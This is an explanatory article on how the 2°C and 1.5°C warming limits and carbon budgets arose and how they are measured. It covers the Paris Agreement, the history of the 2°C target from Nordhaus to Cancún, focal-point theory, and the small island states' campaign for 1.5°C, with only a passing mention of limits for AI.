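# Temperature limits and carbon budgets as shared benchmarks for a gradual risk, and the case for similar limits on AI

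## What the limits measure, and why a gradual problem lacks a deadline of its own

Temperature limits are levels of global warming that governments have agreed to stay below. The Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that 196 parties adopted in December 2015, contains two, 2°C and 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Scientists translate the limits into carbon budgets, which are the quantities of carbon dioxide (CO2) that can be emitted without exceeding them. Governments, courts and companies use the resulting numbers and dates to judge one another's plans. Climate policy relies on such numbers because the world warms by only a few hundredths of a degree a year, and no single shock has forced governments to agree on a response. Artificial intelligence (AI) may also turn out to be a gradual risk, and some proposals for governing it include numerical limits too.

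### The Paris goal and the institutions around it

The Paris Agreement was made under an older treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. Article 2 of the convention, quoted in the UK Met Office's account of the 1.5°C goal, commits the parties to preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means human-caused). The article gives no figure for "dangerous". The parties meet every year at a numbered Conference of the Parties (COP). They adopted a 2°C goal at COP16 in Cancún in 2010 and the Paris Agreement at COP21.

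They rely for the science on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses the published literature but does no research of its own. Its member governments appoint the researchers who carry out the assessments. In 2018, at the request of the Paris conference, the IPCC published a special report on warming of 1.5°C, and in 2023 it completed its sixth general assessment.

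Article 2.1(a) of the Paris Agreement commits governments to holding the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels" and to "pursuing efforts to limit the temperature increase to 1.5°C". The first commitment is stronger, since the text asks only for efforts toward 1.5°C. *Paris temperature goal*, by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates countries' climate policies, stresses the word "holding". Negotiators had considered and rejected wording that would have required only a return to 2°C by 2100. Holding warming below a level requires faster emissions cuts than returning to it, because it rules out overshoot (exceeding a limit for a time and coming back below it later).

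The text also doesn't give a probability, and no emissions plan can guarantee a temperature. Researchers settled on pathways with at least a 66% chance of meeting the 2°C goal, and Climate Action Tracker says few people would defend a goal with only a 50% chance of being met. Yet the strictest 1.5°C pathways that the group accepts keep median warming at or below 1.5°C, which can mean a chance not much better than 50%.

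A separate article of the agreement calls for net zero emissions in the second half of this century, meaning that removals from the air balance whatever emissions remain. Dates for net zero vary partly because people apply the term to different gases. The Met Office gives 2050 for a path to 1.5°C, which is roughly when CO2 reaches net zero in the IPCC's scenarios. Climate Action Tracker gives about 2070 for all greenhouse gases together. The date is later because methane and nitrous oxide from farming are harder to eliminate.

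Under the treaty, each government sets out a plan for its own emissions in a national pledge, formally a nationally determined contribution (NDC). It submits a new pledge every five years, and each is expected to go further than the last. The treaty does not assign each country a share of the emissions cuts, so each government decides the size of its pledge.

A remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 the world can still emit with a stated chance of staying within a temperature limit. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate.

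### Measuring the warming level

The Paris Agreement measures warming from "pre-industrial" levels but does not define the period. As a stand-in, the IPCC uses the average temperature for 1850–1900, a period from which enough thermometer readings survive to estimate a global figure. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that a small amount of warming probably occurred between 1750 and 1850, before the baseline begins.

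Several research groups keep global temperature records, and their figures differ slightly, so whether a given year falls above or below a limit can depend on the record used. For 2024, Forster and colleagues average four records to get 1.51°C. *State of the Global Climate 2024* (2025), from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, gives 1.55°C, plus or minus 0.13°C. The EU's Copernicus service, whose data Scientific American reports, gives 1.6°C. Carbon Brief's *State of the climate*, a review of 2025, compares eight records by first aligning them over 1981–2010 and then converting them to the 1850–1900 baseline by a common method.

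The global mean also combines places that warm at very different speeds. These are the estimates of Forster and colleagues, who follow the IPCC's methods and update its main indicators every year:

| Quantity | °C above the 1850–1900 average |
|---|---|
| Observed, 2024 | 1.51 (± 0.13) |
| Observed, 2025 | 1.39 (± 0.13) |
| Observed, average of 2016–2025 | 1.26 (1.13 to 1.36) |
| Observed over land, average of 2016–2025 | 1.81 (1.63 to 2.07) |
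| Observed over the ocean, average of 2016–2025 | 1.03 (0.83 to 1.14) |
| Human-caused, average of 2016–2025 | 1.24 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| Human-caused, 2025 | 1.37 (1.1 to 1.7) |

On these figures 2024 was above 1.5°C, and newspapers widely reported it as the first such year. One year above 1.5°C does not breach the Paris limit. Celeste Saulo, who heads the WMO, said when the agency announced the 2024 figure that the Paris goals concern decades. A single year's temperature reflects the long-term trend plus natural swings, above all El Niño and La Niña, the warm and cool phases of the tropical Pacific. Forster and colleagues estimate that 2024 was 0.15°C warmer than human influence alone would have made it, and 2022 was 0.06°C cooler.

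The usual remedy for year-to-year variation is a 20-year average. In a Met Office example, the years 2003 to 2022 averaged 1.03°C above the baseline, while single years in that span ranged from 0.81°C to 1.27°C. If long-term warming were exactly 1.5°C, some years would likewise be above that level and others below it.

A 20-year average describes the middle of its period, so scientists who relied on observations alone would confirm a breach about ten years late. If warming reached 1.5°C in 2030, they could formally say so only in 2040. This delay is a serious defect in a limit meant to guide action, and the treaty does not resolve it because it does not specify how to decide that the world has reached a warming level.

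Researchers therefore also estimate the human-caused part of warming in the current year. Forster and colleagues average the results of three statistical methods that each separate the effects of greenhouse gases and other human influences from those of the sun, volcanoes and internal variability. For 2025 they get 1.37°C. The Global Carbon Budget 2026 gives the same figure, according to *全球增溫控在1.5度內 碳預算估不到4年耗盡* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

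Most of the gap between 1.37°C and the ten-year average of 1.24°C arises because 2025 is four and a half years after the midpoint of 2016–2025. Human-caused warming is rising by about 0.27°C per decade, which adds 0.12°C over that time.

At the same rate, human-caused warming would rise from 1.37°C to 1.5°C in about five years, so the University of Leeds' *The Earth is accumulating heat at an accelerating rate* projects that it will reach 1.5°C around 2030 if current emissions continue. That date is rough because the likely range for 2025 is 1.1°C to 1.7°C. Warming may already have passed 1.5°C, or, at the low end of the range, may be some fifteen years short of it.

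### Why warming seldom produces a focusing event

The date around 2030 exists only because governments chose 1.5°C. Many other policy problems become urgent through what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible shock from outside that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 in a study of how issues gain attention in Washington. He thought that a new policy needs a recognised problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood to come together. A crisis or disaster can draw officials' attention to a problem when statistics about it have not, which is often the case.

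Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, applying it also to symbols that catch on and to policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it, and *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his criteria. The event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm, or reveals possible harm, to a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

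The grounding of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* off Alaska in 1989 fits this pattern. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for years, but after the spill it passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, partly credits the televised pictures of oiled wildlife in a wilderness, and suggests that the same spill in an industrial port might have seemed like just one of many insults to the environment.

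Even a shock of that kind does not guarantee a change in the law. DeLeo and colleagues point out that school shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change the law, because the opposing camps each flood the debate with their own account of the problem. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) had already found that interest groups often work to expand or contain an issue after an event.

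Global warming meets almost none of the criteria. It is neither sudden nor confined to one place, and scientists knew of it long before most voters did. Temperatures rise by about 0.03°C a year, which is less than the natural swings between years. 2025 was 0.12°C cooler than 2024, a drop equal to about four years of warming, so annual temperatures alone are unlikely to keep up the pressure for action.

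Floods, fires and heatwaves are a better fit, and warming makes many of them worse. But each strikes one region, and the most obvious responses are local, such as higher flood walls or better warnings. Cutting emissions would take decades to protect the flooded town, and would work only if most other countries cut theirs too. Warming changes the odds and severity of these disasters, so opponents can still call any one of them bad weather. A climate disaster can therefore change policy without settling the most important question for the climate, which is how much warming all countries together will accept.

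Slow problems usually reach the agenda through indicators, meaning statistics that worsen over time. DeLeo and colleagues tested a similar idea with infectious diseases by comparing case numbers for several outbreaks with mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020. Only COVID-19 and SARS, whose cases mounted within months, had a statistically significant effect on mentions in both. Avian influenza, which built up over years, did not. Swine influenza and the 2014 Ebola epidemic also did not, even though they spread quickly, so speed doesn't fully explain the difference.

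A slow build-up gives governments time to prepare, but the preparations tend to be for coping with the hazard rather than removing its cause. The study did not test climate change, though it lists sea-level rise among the long crises to which its approach might extend.

The same researchers had the impression that during the pandemic the public paid little attention to individual cases and more to milestones such as 100,000 deaths, though they did not measure this. If they are right, a round number can give a gradual process some of the visibility of an event. A temperature limit is a similar milestone, except that governments chose it in advance.

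### Focal points

Choosing a limit in advance is difficult because many warming levels could serve and every government would prefer a slightly different one. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people settle on the same option in such situations. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a puzzle in which two strangers must meet in New York City but have not agreed on a place and cannot communicate. When he put the puzzle to students in the 1950s, a large share chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, and many of those who also had to pick a time chose noon.

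Two people can meet at Grand Central without arranging it if each expects the other to go there and to expect the same in return, even though the station has no special merit as a meeting place. Schelling called such a solution a focal point, meaning an option that separate parties choose because each expects the others to choose it.

Schelling explained to Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, where the idea came from. On a drive across the United States, he and two college friends lost one another for a while in San Antonio. Afterwards each worked out alone where to meet if it happened again in another city, and all three picked the main post office. Every city had exactly one, any police officer could direct them to it, and they were already collecting their mail at post offices along the route.

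Focal points depend on what the parties have in common. The students who answered "Grand Central" were mostly at Yale. Their trains to New York ended at that station, and couples from separate men's and women's colleges met under its clock. Schelling said that later students almost never gave that answer.

Unlike the strangers in New York, negotiators can talk to each other, but they usually want different things. Schelling thought that focal points matter in open bargaining too, because something has to lead the parties to expect the same outcome. The evidence is mixed. The American Economic Association's *Can Schelling’s focal points help us understand high-stakes negotiations?* (2017) describes an experiment by Andrea Isoni and colleagues in which pairs of players had 90 seconds to divide discs worth money on a board. If both still claimed the same disc at the end, neither got anything.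 The position of the discs had no bearing on the rules, but it suggested that each player should take the nearer ones.

Many pairs ignored the hint and held out for the most valuable disc until the last moment. In one lopsided layout, though, the player favoured by the positions earned 10% more on average over 72 matches. The players were bargaining over a few dollars, which is very different from negotiating a treaty. Still, governments at a COP resemble these players more than they resemble the strangers in New York, and the experiment gives reason to expect that an obvious number would influence their bargaining without deciding it.

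People disagree about whether the temperature limits work in this way. The governments of small island states regard 1.5°C as a survival line. They base it on the harm that warming beyond it would cause, so they cannot accept a more convenient figure instead. Others see the limits as a way to coordinate, useful because so many parties have settled on the same number, even if a slightly different one would have worked as well. Critics consider the limits misleading because they are round figures that are hard to measure and that no particular government has to answer for.

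## How 2°C became the agreed limit, 1975 to 2010

Governments formally adopted 2°C at Cancún in 2010, thirty-five years after the figure appeared in a paper on energy economics. The IPCC, which avoids recommending policy, never proposed it. Between 1975 and 2010, researchers and officials measured the 2°C from different baselines and paired it with lower and lower CO2 concentrations.

### Nordhaus's guess

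The economist William Nordhaus wrote *Can We Control Carbon Dioxide?* (1975) at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. He set out to find the cheapest way for the world's energy system to stay under a ceiling on CO2. He knew of nobody who had suggested a ceiling, so he had to choose one himself.

He argued that, as a first approximation, the climate should stay within its normal long-term range. Global temperatures had varied by around 5°C between types of climate, and the climate of the 1970s was already near the warm end. Another 2 or 3°C would make the world warmer than at any time in the last several hundred thousand years. He measured warming from the temperature of his own day, so his 2°C was slightly warmer than 2°C above pre-industrial levels.

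Nordhaus set his ceiling at a doubling of atmospheric CO2 rather than at this figure. Scientists at the time expected a doubling to cause between 0.6 and 2.4°C of warming. He also tested a stricter ceiling and a looser one. In his model, uncontrolled emissions would double CO2 around 2030, but the cheapest plan required no cuts until the 25-year period centred on 2020. He called his way of setting the ceiling "deeply unsatisfactory" and the results "rough guesses", and he wasn't sure he had correctly judged whether CO2 should rise or fall.

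In 1977, Nordhaus repeated his remark about past climates. Carbon Brief's *Two degrees* (2014) describes it as tangential in both papers, but quotes Carlo and Julia Jaeger, who researched the target's history, as calling it "perhaps the first suggestion" of 2°C as a critical limit. Cointe, Ravon and Guérin (2011), in *2°C*, a history written for the French institute IDDRI, are more cautious, pointing out that Nordhaus used a doubling of CO2 and 2°C of warming as a reference case for weighing costs and benefits, without taking a position on how much warming was acceptable.

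### From a reference case to a danger line

The proposal to treat 2°C as an upper limit reached an international meeting in 1987, when the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a small expert panel that preceded the IPCC, met in Bellagio, Italy. A report for the group, which the Stockholm Environment Institute published in 1990, considered several ways to set a limit, including sea level and CO2 concentration. It gave 2°C as the temperature limit for avoiding the worst effects, but it also gave a lower level of 1°C. Warming beyond that level "may elicit rapid, unpredictable, and non-linear responses" and damage ecosystems extensively, according to a passage quoted by Carbon Brief. The report therefore did not present all warming below 2°C as safe, but this qualification largely disappeared once officials began to quote only the higher figure.

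In 1991, Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart graded the effects of warming on a traffic-light scale and proposed 2°C as the threshold of dangerous climate change. Cointe and colleagues regard this choice too as mainly illustrative. Vellinga and Swart needed a number to show how a long-term goal could guide a path of emissions cuts and the first steps along it.

### The German council's derivation

The German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a panel of scientists that advises the German government, tried to derive a limit more systematically. It published *Szenario zur Ableitung globaler CO2-Reduktionsziele und Umsetzungsstrategien* in March 1995, just before the first COP opened in Berlin. The council first decided how much climate change people and nature could tolerate, then calculated which emissions would keep the world within those bounds. Most studies worked in the opposite direction,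 starting from a forecast of emissions and calculating the resulting climate.

The temperature bounds came from the recent geological past, which shaped today's environment:

1. The council took the lowest global average of that period, 10.4°C in the last ice age, and the highest, 16.1°C in the Eemian, the warm interval before it.
2. It widened this range by 0.5°C at each end, to between 9.9 and 16.6°C.
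3. It put the global average of the mid-1990s at 15.3°C, which left 1.3°C before the ceiling.

Expressing the ceiling as a rise above pre-industrial levels means adding the warming that had already occurred. The European Environment Agency's 1996 report *Climate Change* gives the IPCC's estimate at the time as 0.3 to 0.6°C since the late nineteenth century. That puts the ceiling at 1.6 to 1.9°C, which rounds to 2°C.

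The result depends heavily on the half-degree margin. Without it, only 0.8°C of further warming would have remained, and the limit would have been 1.1 to 1.4°C above the late nineteenth century, below even the stricter Paris limit of 1.5°C. WBGU described the margin as a precaution, though it raised the upper limit. The council had set all its bounds wide to avoid overstating the cuts required, and it regarded the resulting cuts as a minimum.

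Like Nordhaus, the council assumed that a climate the earth had already experienced was tolerable. That assumption is more plausible for ecosystems than for people, since there were no farms or coastal cities in the Eemian. The council therefore added a second test based on cost. Economists thought that climate damage and adaptation costing 3 to 5% of the world's gross product would seriously disrupt society, and the council accepted 5% as the most society could bear.

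Most published estimates put the annual cost of doubling CO2 by 2100 at only 1 to 2%. But they left out droughts, floods and storms, and the council judged that including these could raise the cost to 5%. In its models, the doubling caused warming of 0.2°C per decade, so the council adopted that as the maximum rate. The permitted rate would fall to zero as the temperature approached the ceiling.

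The council calculated from these bounds that total future emissions must not exceed about 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, or perhaps 2,000 billion given the uncertainty in its models. This was an early form of carbon budget, although it covered centuries and the council called the whole exercise a thought experiment. After about five years, emissions would have to start falling by just under 1% a year and continue to do so for more than 150 years. If they kept rising, the world would reach the edge of the tolerable range in less than 30 years and would then have to cut emissions by about 40% within a few years.

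### The EU's 2°C and 550 parts per million

The EU's environment ministers, including Germany's Angela Merkel and the United Kingdom's John Gummer, endorsed the 2°C limit in Luxembourg on 25 June 1996. According to Carbon Brief, they were the first political body to do so. In conclusions reproduced by the European Environment Agency, they stated that global average temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level, and that CO2 concentrations below 550 parts per million (ppm) should therefore guide efforts to limit emissions.

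The limit attracted little notice at first. European Voice (1996), a Brussels newspaper, gave the ministers' climate statement three sentences in its account of the meeting and did not mention 2°C. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded that Brendan Howlin of Ireland, speaking for the EU at the second COP in July, told delegates that concentrations below 550 ppm should guide global efforts.

The two numbers did not fit together well. Their relationship depends on climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of CO2. Each doubling adds about the same amount of warming, so from a pre-industrial level of 280 ppm:

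warming = sensitivity × log₂(concentration ÷ 280)

With a sensitivity of 3°C, 550 ppm gives 3 × log₂(550 ÷ 280), or about 2.9°C. Published estimates of sensitivity ran from 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a best guess between 2.5 and 3°C, and the answer varies widely across that range:

| Climate sensitivity (°C per doubling) | Eventual warming at 550 ppm (°C) | CO2 level that gives 2°C (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 706 |
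| 2.0 | 1.9 | 560 |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 488 |
| 3.0 | 2.9 | 444 |
| 4.5 | 4.4 | 381 |

These figures count CO2 alone, and other greenhouse gases would add to the warming. The ministers did ask for concentrations *below* 550 ppm, and they wanted the other gases stabilised too. The European Environment Agency also read the objective as a limit for the year 2100, when the oceans' slow response would still be delaying part of the warming. Even so, a government that aimed for just under 550 ppm would have kept to 2°C in the long run only if climate sensitivity were about 2°C or less.

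The 550 ppm concentration was probably chosen because it was familiar. It is almost exactly twice the pre-industrial level, and modellers had long used a doubling as their standard experiment. In its 2001 assessment, which Cointe and colleagues quote, the IPCC said that earlier studies had used 550 ppm as a benchmark, possibly because politicians mentioned it so often. Politicians could then cite this research on a number they already favoured.

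The same assessment equated the EU's 2°C limit with roughly 450 ppm of CO2, or 550 ppm of CO2 equivalent with other greenhouse gases included. By 2007 the IPCC reported that CO2 would have to stabilise below about 400 ppm for warming to be likely to stay under 2°C. The concentration associated with the limit had fallen by more than a quarter in eleven years, although the limit was still 2°C.

New research had also found serious harm at lower temperatures than earlier studies had, which was a reason to lower the limit, but rising emissions made even 2°C look hard to achieve. Cointe and colleagues conclude that the 2°C limit lasted because so many people already used it and could reinterpret it without abandoning it.

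### Why negotiators settled on a temperature

A concentration target has clear scientific advantages. Emissions raise the concentration of greenhouse gases, which traps heat, which raises temperatures and so causes damage, and each step adds uncertainty. Concentrations come early in this chain, and they are easy to measure precisely because the gases spread evenly through the atmosphere. In the 1990s climate scientists mostly studied how to stabilise concentrations, and the UNFCCC defines its objective as stabilising them.

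In 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which gave industrialised countries emissions targets up to 2012 but left aside the question of a long-term limit. The EU said little more about 2°C until March 2005, when its heads of government reaffirmed the limit and the European Commission set out the chances of meeting it at various greenhouse gas concentrations. In 2007 the Commission also proposed how to divide the emissions cuts between industrialised and developing countries.

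Other governments were slow to follow. In the UN talks of 2005 to 2007, the small island states were the only other group to discuss 2°C, and they rejected it as too weak. The United States reportedly had the figure removed from a draft that Merkel, by then chancellor, had proposed for a G8 summit. Carbon Brief dates this to 2008, but 2007 is more likely because Germany hosted the G8 that year. At Bali in December 2007, governments agreed to negotiate a long-term global goal for emissions cuts.

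The EU expected that once governments had agreed on a temperature, they could use it to derive a greenhouse gas concentration, a year for emissions to peak, the cuts needed by 2020 and 2050, and each group's share. Cointe and colleagues counted how often each target appeared in negotiating texts, submissions and scientific papers. Mentions of 2°C and of concentrations rose and fell together until about 2008, when 2°C began to appear much more often. The researchers warn that their counting tool was rudimentary, but the shift matches the draft agreements, which no longer included concentrations by the time of the Copenhagen conference in 2009.

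This is partly because temperature is easier to understand. Thomas Stocker, who co-chaired one of the IPCC's working groups, told Carbon Brief that the 2°C target's strength was that it was "pragmatic, simple and straightforward to understand and communicate". Temperature also connects the two halves of the negotiations, because researchers use it to describe both the damage from warming and the emissions paths that lead to it.

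The 2°C limit also committed governments to less, because it is compatible with very different amounts of CO2, depending on how sensitive the climate is and how much risk of exceeding the limit one accepts (see the table above). A government could endorse 2°C in good faith and assume whichever concentration suited it. Cointe and colleagues suggest that this flexibility attracted the United States, which could promise only limited cuts in the near term, and China and India, which refused commitments unless industrialised countries did much more. China had tried to make energy efficiency the benchmark instead but found little support, partly because the poorest countries were calling for a stricter limit of 1.5°C. For the large emerging economies, 2°C was a compromise that left open how the cuts would be divided.

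The negotiators did not record such motives in their texts, so this explanation rests mainly on the governments' interests and the order of events. But it fits what the negotiators kept and dropped.

### Copenhagen and Cancún

In July 2009 the leaders of the G8 met at L'Aquila in Italy and recognised the 2°C limit. The Major Economies Forum, which also included China, India and Brazil, did the same. Five months later, on the last night of the Copenhagen conference, a group of leaders negotiated the Copenhagen Accord. In it they recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, and called for emissions cuts to achieve this. They left out the greenhouse gas concentration, the peak year and the global emissions cuts that the EU had wanted alongside the limit.

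The Copenhagen Accord did not state a baseline for its 2°C limit, and Cointe and colleagues note that it was unclear whether the limit applied to warming in 2100 or to the eventual warming. The Accord called for a review by 2015 that would consider strengthening the limit to 1.5°C. The full conference took note of the Accord but did not adopt it. The parties formally adopted the limit a year later in the Cancún Agreements, which added the words "above pre-industrial levels".

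Historians differ over how far back to trace this decision. Randalls's *History of the 2°C climate target* (2010) traces it to the rules of thumb that economists and scientists developed from the 1970s, including the traffic-light scheme. Cointe and colleagues draw on his work but conclude that the target has "no clear origin", because people in several fields adopted the same figure for different reasons until repetition made it hard to avoid.

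The two accounts are compatible, and the documents partly support each. Nordhaus and the WBGU both reasoned from past climates, which suggests a shared way of thinking. But Nordhaus was looking for a workable assumption and settled on a CO2 ceiling, while the WBGU arrived at 1.3°C above the temperature of the mid-1990s. Neither had shown that 2°C above pre-industrial levels is a physical threshold in the climate. The "scientific view" that leaders recognised at Copenhagen also came partly from governments, since the IPCC had cited 2°C in 2001 as a limit adopted by the EU.

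## The small island states' case: 1.5°C as a condition of survival

More than 100 countries supported a limit of 1.5°C by the end of the Copenhagen conference, but they won only a promise in the Accord to review the 2°C goal. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a negotiating group of island and low-lying coastal countries that now has 39 members, led the demand. The AOSIS governments started from how much warming their own countries could survive, rather than from the earth's past temperatures, as Nordhaus and the WBGU had.

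James Fletcher was St Lucia's environment minister during the Paris talks, and the climate scientist Bill Hare advised him. In *Why 1.5C matters*, they write, "This target was never about feasibility; it was about safety." In their view, the limit should not depend on what cuts large emitters consider realistic.

### What the islands stand to lose

Rising seas are the most obvious threat. In 1990 the IPCC warned that people in countries that lie almost entirely within three metres of sea level, such as Kiribati, Tuvalu and the Maldives, could lose much of their beaches and farmland. Two years earlier Kiribati's president, Ieremia Tabai, had told reporters that if the scientists were right, countries like his would be gone within 50 to 60 years. *Leading from the Frontline* (Morgan, Carter and Manoa, 2024), a history of Pacific climate diplomacy, quotes both warnings. It also quotes Australia's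 prime minister John Howard, who in 1997 dismissed such fears as "exaggerated" and "apocalyptic".

Sea level takes centuries to respond fully to warming, so a temperature limit slows and reduces the rise without stopping it. Experts who advised a UN review of the 2°C goal between 2013 and 2015 expected that the long-term rise might stay below one metre at 1.5°C and exceed it at 2°C. Fletcher and Hare therefore claim only that, at the lower limit, at least some AOSIS members could hope to survive with most of their land intact.

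Coral reefs shelter atolls from waves and supply the sand that forms them. The same experts thought that up to half of the world's reefs might survive at 1.5°C, whereas the risk of mass bleaching would be very high at 2°C. *Submission on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States* (2026) describes 1.5°C as the threshold for the survival of marine ecosystems worldwide. That claim is stronger than the experts' estimate, which implied that at least half the reefs would be lost even if governments kept to the limit.

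People on atolls depend on rain and on a thin layer of fresh groundwater that floats on saltier water. Waves that wash over the land can spoil the groundwater, so an island may become uninhabitable long before it is submerged. Fletcher and Hare include water scarcity among the harms that intensify beyond 1.5°C. But the evidence on water was thinner than the evidence on reefs. A World Bank expert told the review that water availability would fall by 20% at 2°C and by 50% at 4°C. That comparison did little to show what an atoll would gain from a 1.5°C limit.

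Richer countries can respond to some of these threats by building sea walls or moving people inland. People on an atoll have no inland to move to, and the review's participants pointed out that forced relocation would mean giving up their livelihoods and culture as well as their homes. AOSIS distinguishes between "soft" limits to adaptation, which more money could overcome, and "hard" limits, beyond which no available measure works.

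### From Malé to Copenhagen

The alliance grew out of a 1989 conference on sea-level rise held in Malé, the capital of the Maldives, and its members founded it in Geneva the following year. Before calling for a temperature limit, the alliance proposed a fund during the UNFCCC negotiations, paid for by industrialised countries on the "polluter pays" principle, to compensate countries for climate damage. The convention did not include it. In 1994 AOSIS put forward a draft protocol, first written by Nauru, that would have required industrialised countries to cut CO2 emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2005. Governments did not adopt that either, although Morgan and colleagues credit it with making weaker proposals harder to defend and preparing the way for the Kyoto Protocol.

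The temperature campaign began in 2008, when AOSIS commissioned the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research to study what 2°C of warming would mean for small islands. The researchers concluded that it would be devastating, and at COP14 in Poznań that December, AOSIS proposed a limit of 1.5°C. The study was evidence that 2°C was too high for the islands, but not that 1.5°C was low enough. Tuvalu wanted warming to stay "well below" 1.5°C, and some Caribbean states said at Copenhagen that even 1.5°C would undermine their survival.

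AOSIS launched the slogan "1.5 to stay alive" in 2009. *Hot from the '1.5 to survive' camp at COP15* (2009), a December post on the blog of DFID, the British aid ministry, reported that the campaign already had a Caribbean song, badges and T-shirts. The slogan connected an abstract global average to the fate of particular people, which the 2°C limit had never done.

The islands also faced pressure from Australia. In August 2009 its prime minister, Kevin Rudd, persuaded Pacific leaders at a regional summit in Cairns to sign a statement supporting 2°C and a halving of global emissions by 2050. The leaders returned to the AOSIS position at Copenhagen, where Tuvalu and AOSIS each proposed a treaty text with a 1.5°C limit and an 85% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. Tuvalu's prime minister, Apisai Ielemia, complained that Rudd was lobbying Pacific governments to weaken their position.

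Tuvalu's negotiator halted the talks at one stage with his appeals for the proposal. Common Dreams (2009) reported that 48 of the least developed countries backed AOSIS, but that Yvo de Boer, the UN's top climate official, implied the proposal had little chance. According to Common Dreams (2015), Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, asked on behalf of AOSIS on 16 December for a limit "well below" 1.5°C.

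The proposal divided the developing countries, which usually tried to negotiate as a bloc. China and India opposed it, and some delegates blamed Tuvalu for the split. Webster's *A brief history of the 1.5C target* cites an account of the final hours in which Chinese delegates argued for deleting 1.5°C from the text. President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives asked them, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The Accord ultimately mentioned 1.5°C only in its clause on a review.

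### The review and its expert dialogue

At Cancún in 2010 the parties formally agreed to hold the review. Two years later they set up a Structured Expert Dialogue to give it a scientific basis. AOSIS later said it had proposed the dialogue. The review probably looked like a small concession to governments that wanted to keep 2°C, but it guaranteed the islands a place on the agenda and a chance to question scientists in front of every other party.

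Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland and Zou Ji of China co-facilitated the dialogue, which consisted of four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015. According to their *Final report of the structured expert dialogue on the 2013−2015 review* (Fischlin and Zou, 2015), it lasted 34.5 hours in total. Fifty-three experts, most of them IPCC authors, gave presentations, and delegates then asked about 260 questions. Many delegates knew the IPCC's reports well, and would cite a statement from a particular page and ask its author to confirm it so that the finding entered the UN record.

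The discussions soon revealed that few studies had examined 1.5°C of warming. The IPCC had rated climate risks for 2°C and 4°C, so its experts improvised by counting each step up the risk scale, such as from "very low" to "low", as one unit. They estimated that going from 1.5°C to 2°C would raise the key risks by half a unit on average, and by more for coral reefs, polar regions and low-lying coasts. The global average is of limited use to a country whose main risks would all rise by more than that.

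In UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015), the co-facilitators set out their conclusions in ten messages. They recommended treating 2°C as a "defence line" that governments should defend stringently while trying to keep warming lower. They rejected the idea that it was a "guardrail" up to which everyone would be safe, because severe harm was already occurring at 0.85°C. They also accepted that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust", and that limiting warming to that level would cost more and depend more heavily on removing CO2 from the air.

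Rueanna Haynes, who negotiated for AOSIS, put this more strongly when she told Carbon Brief that the underlying message was that 2°C was inadequate and needed strengthening. The co-facilitators had called the guardrail *concept* inadequate. They advised aiming as far below 2°C as possible but did not endorse 1.5°C as the new limit. They did agree with the islands that what counts as "safe" is a value judgement, and that the present level of warming may be unsafe for a village that already suffers severe damage.

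Saudi Arabia, China and India tried to keep these conclusions out of the negotiations. When delegates met in Bonn in June 2015 to decide what to do with the report, AOSIS wanted them to recommend strengthening the goal and wanted the UN to measure countries' new pledges against 1.5°C. The three countries wanted a purely procedural outcome that recorded the work without repeating the findings.

*2013-2015 review* (Chiew, 2015), written for the Third World Network, a developing-country advocacy group, gives Saudi Arabia's reasons. Saudi delegates objected that the report rested on the value judgements of IPCC authors and the two co-facilitators. They also argued that nobody could choose between 2°C and 1.5°C without considering food production, development and the different responsibilities of rich and poor countries. This was a serious argument, since the convention mentions all three, and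 the co-facilitators themselves had said that a limit involves value judgements. Brazil was more flexible and asked that any decision mention how difficult 1.5°C would be.

In the second week the parties mostly discussed procedure. According to Chiew's follow-up report, *2013-2015 Review* (2015), Saudi delegates claimed that a mandate to "report" on the findings did not allow anyone to summarise them, and asked for a break to consult lawyers about the word. The parties met for six hours on 9 June without resolving the dispute, and postponed it to Paris. Climate Action Network's *No see! No hear! No say?* (2015), a campaigners' bulletin, accused Saudi Arabia of "backsliding". In Paris an island negotiator again complained that Saudi Arabia and India would not let the report's content go forward.

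They could not keep the report's ideas out of the main treaty talks. The co-facilitators had written of a buffer zone that would keep warming "well below 2 °C", and the Paris Agreement uses the same words. The negotiators had the report, though the shared wording does not prove that they took the phrase from it.

### The bargain in Paris

By December 2015, 106 countries supported a 1.5°C limit. They included members of the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of highly exposed developing countries that the Philippines then chaired. Because the forum's members were not all islands, opponents could not treat the demand as a special request from a few very small states. The forum's chair had made a submission to the UN that spring and pressed for time to present it in Bonn.

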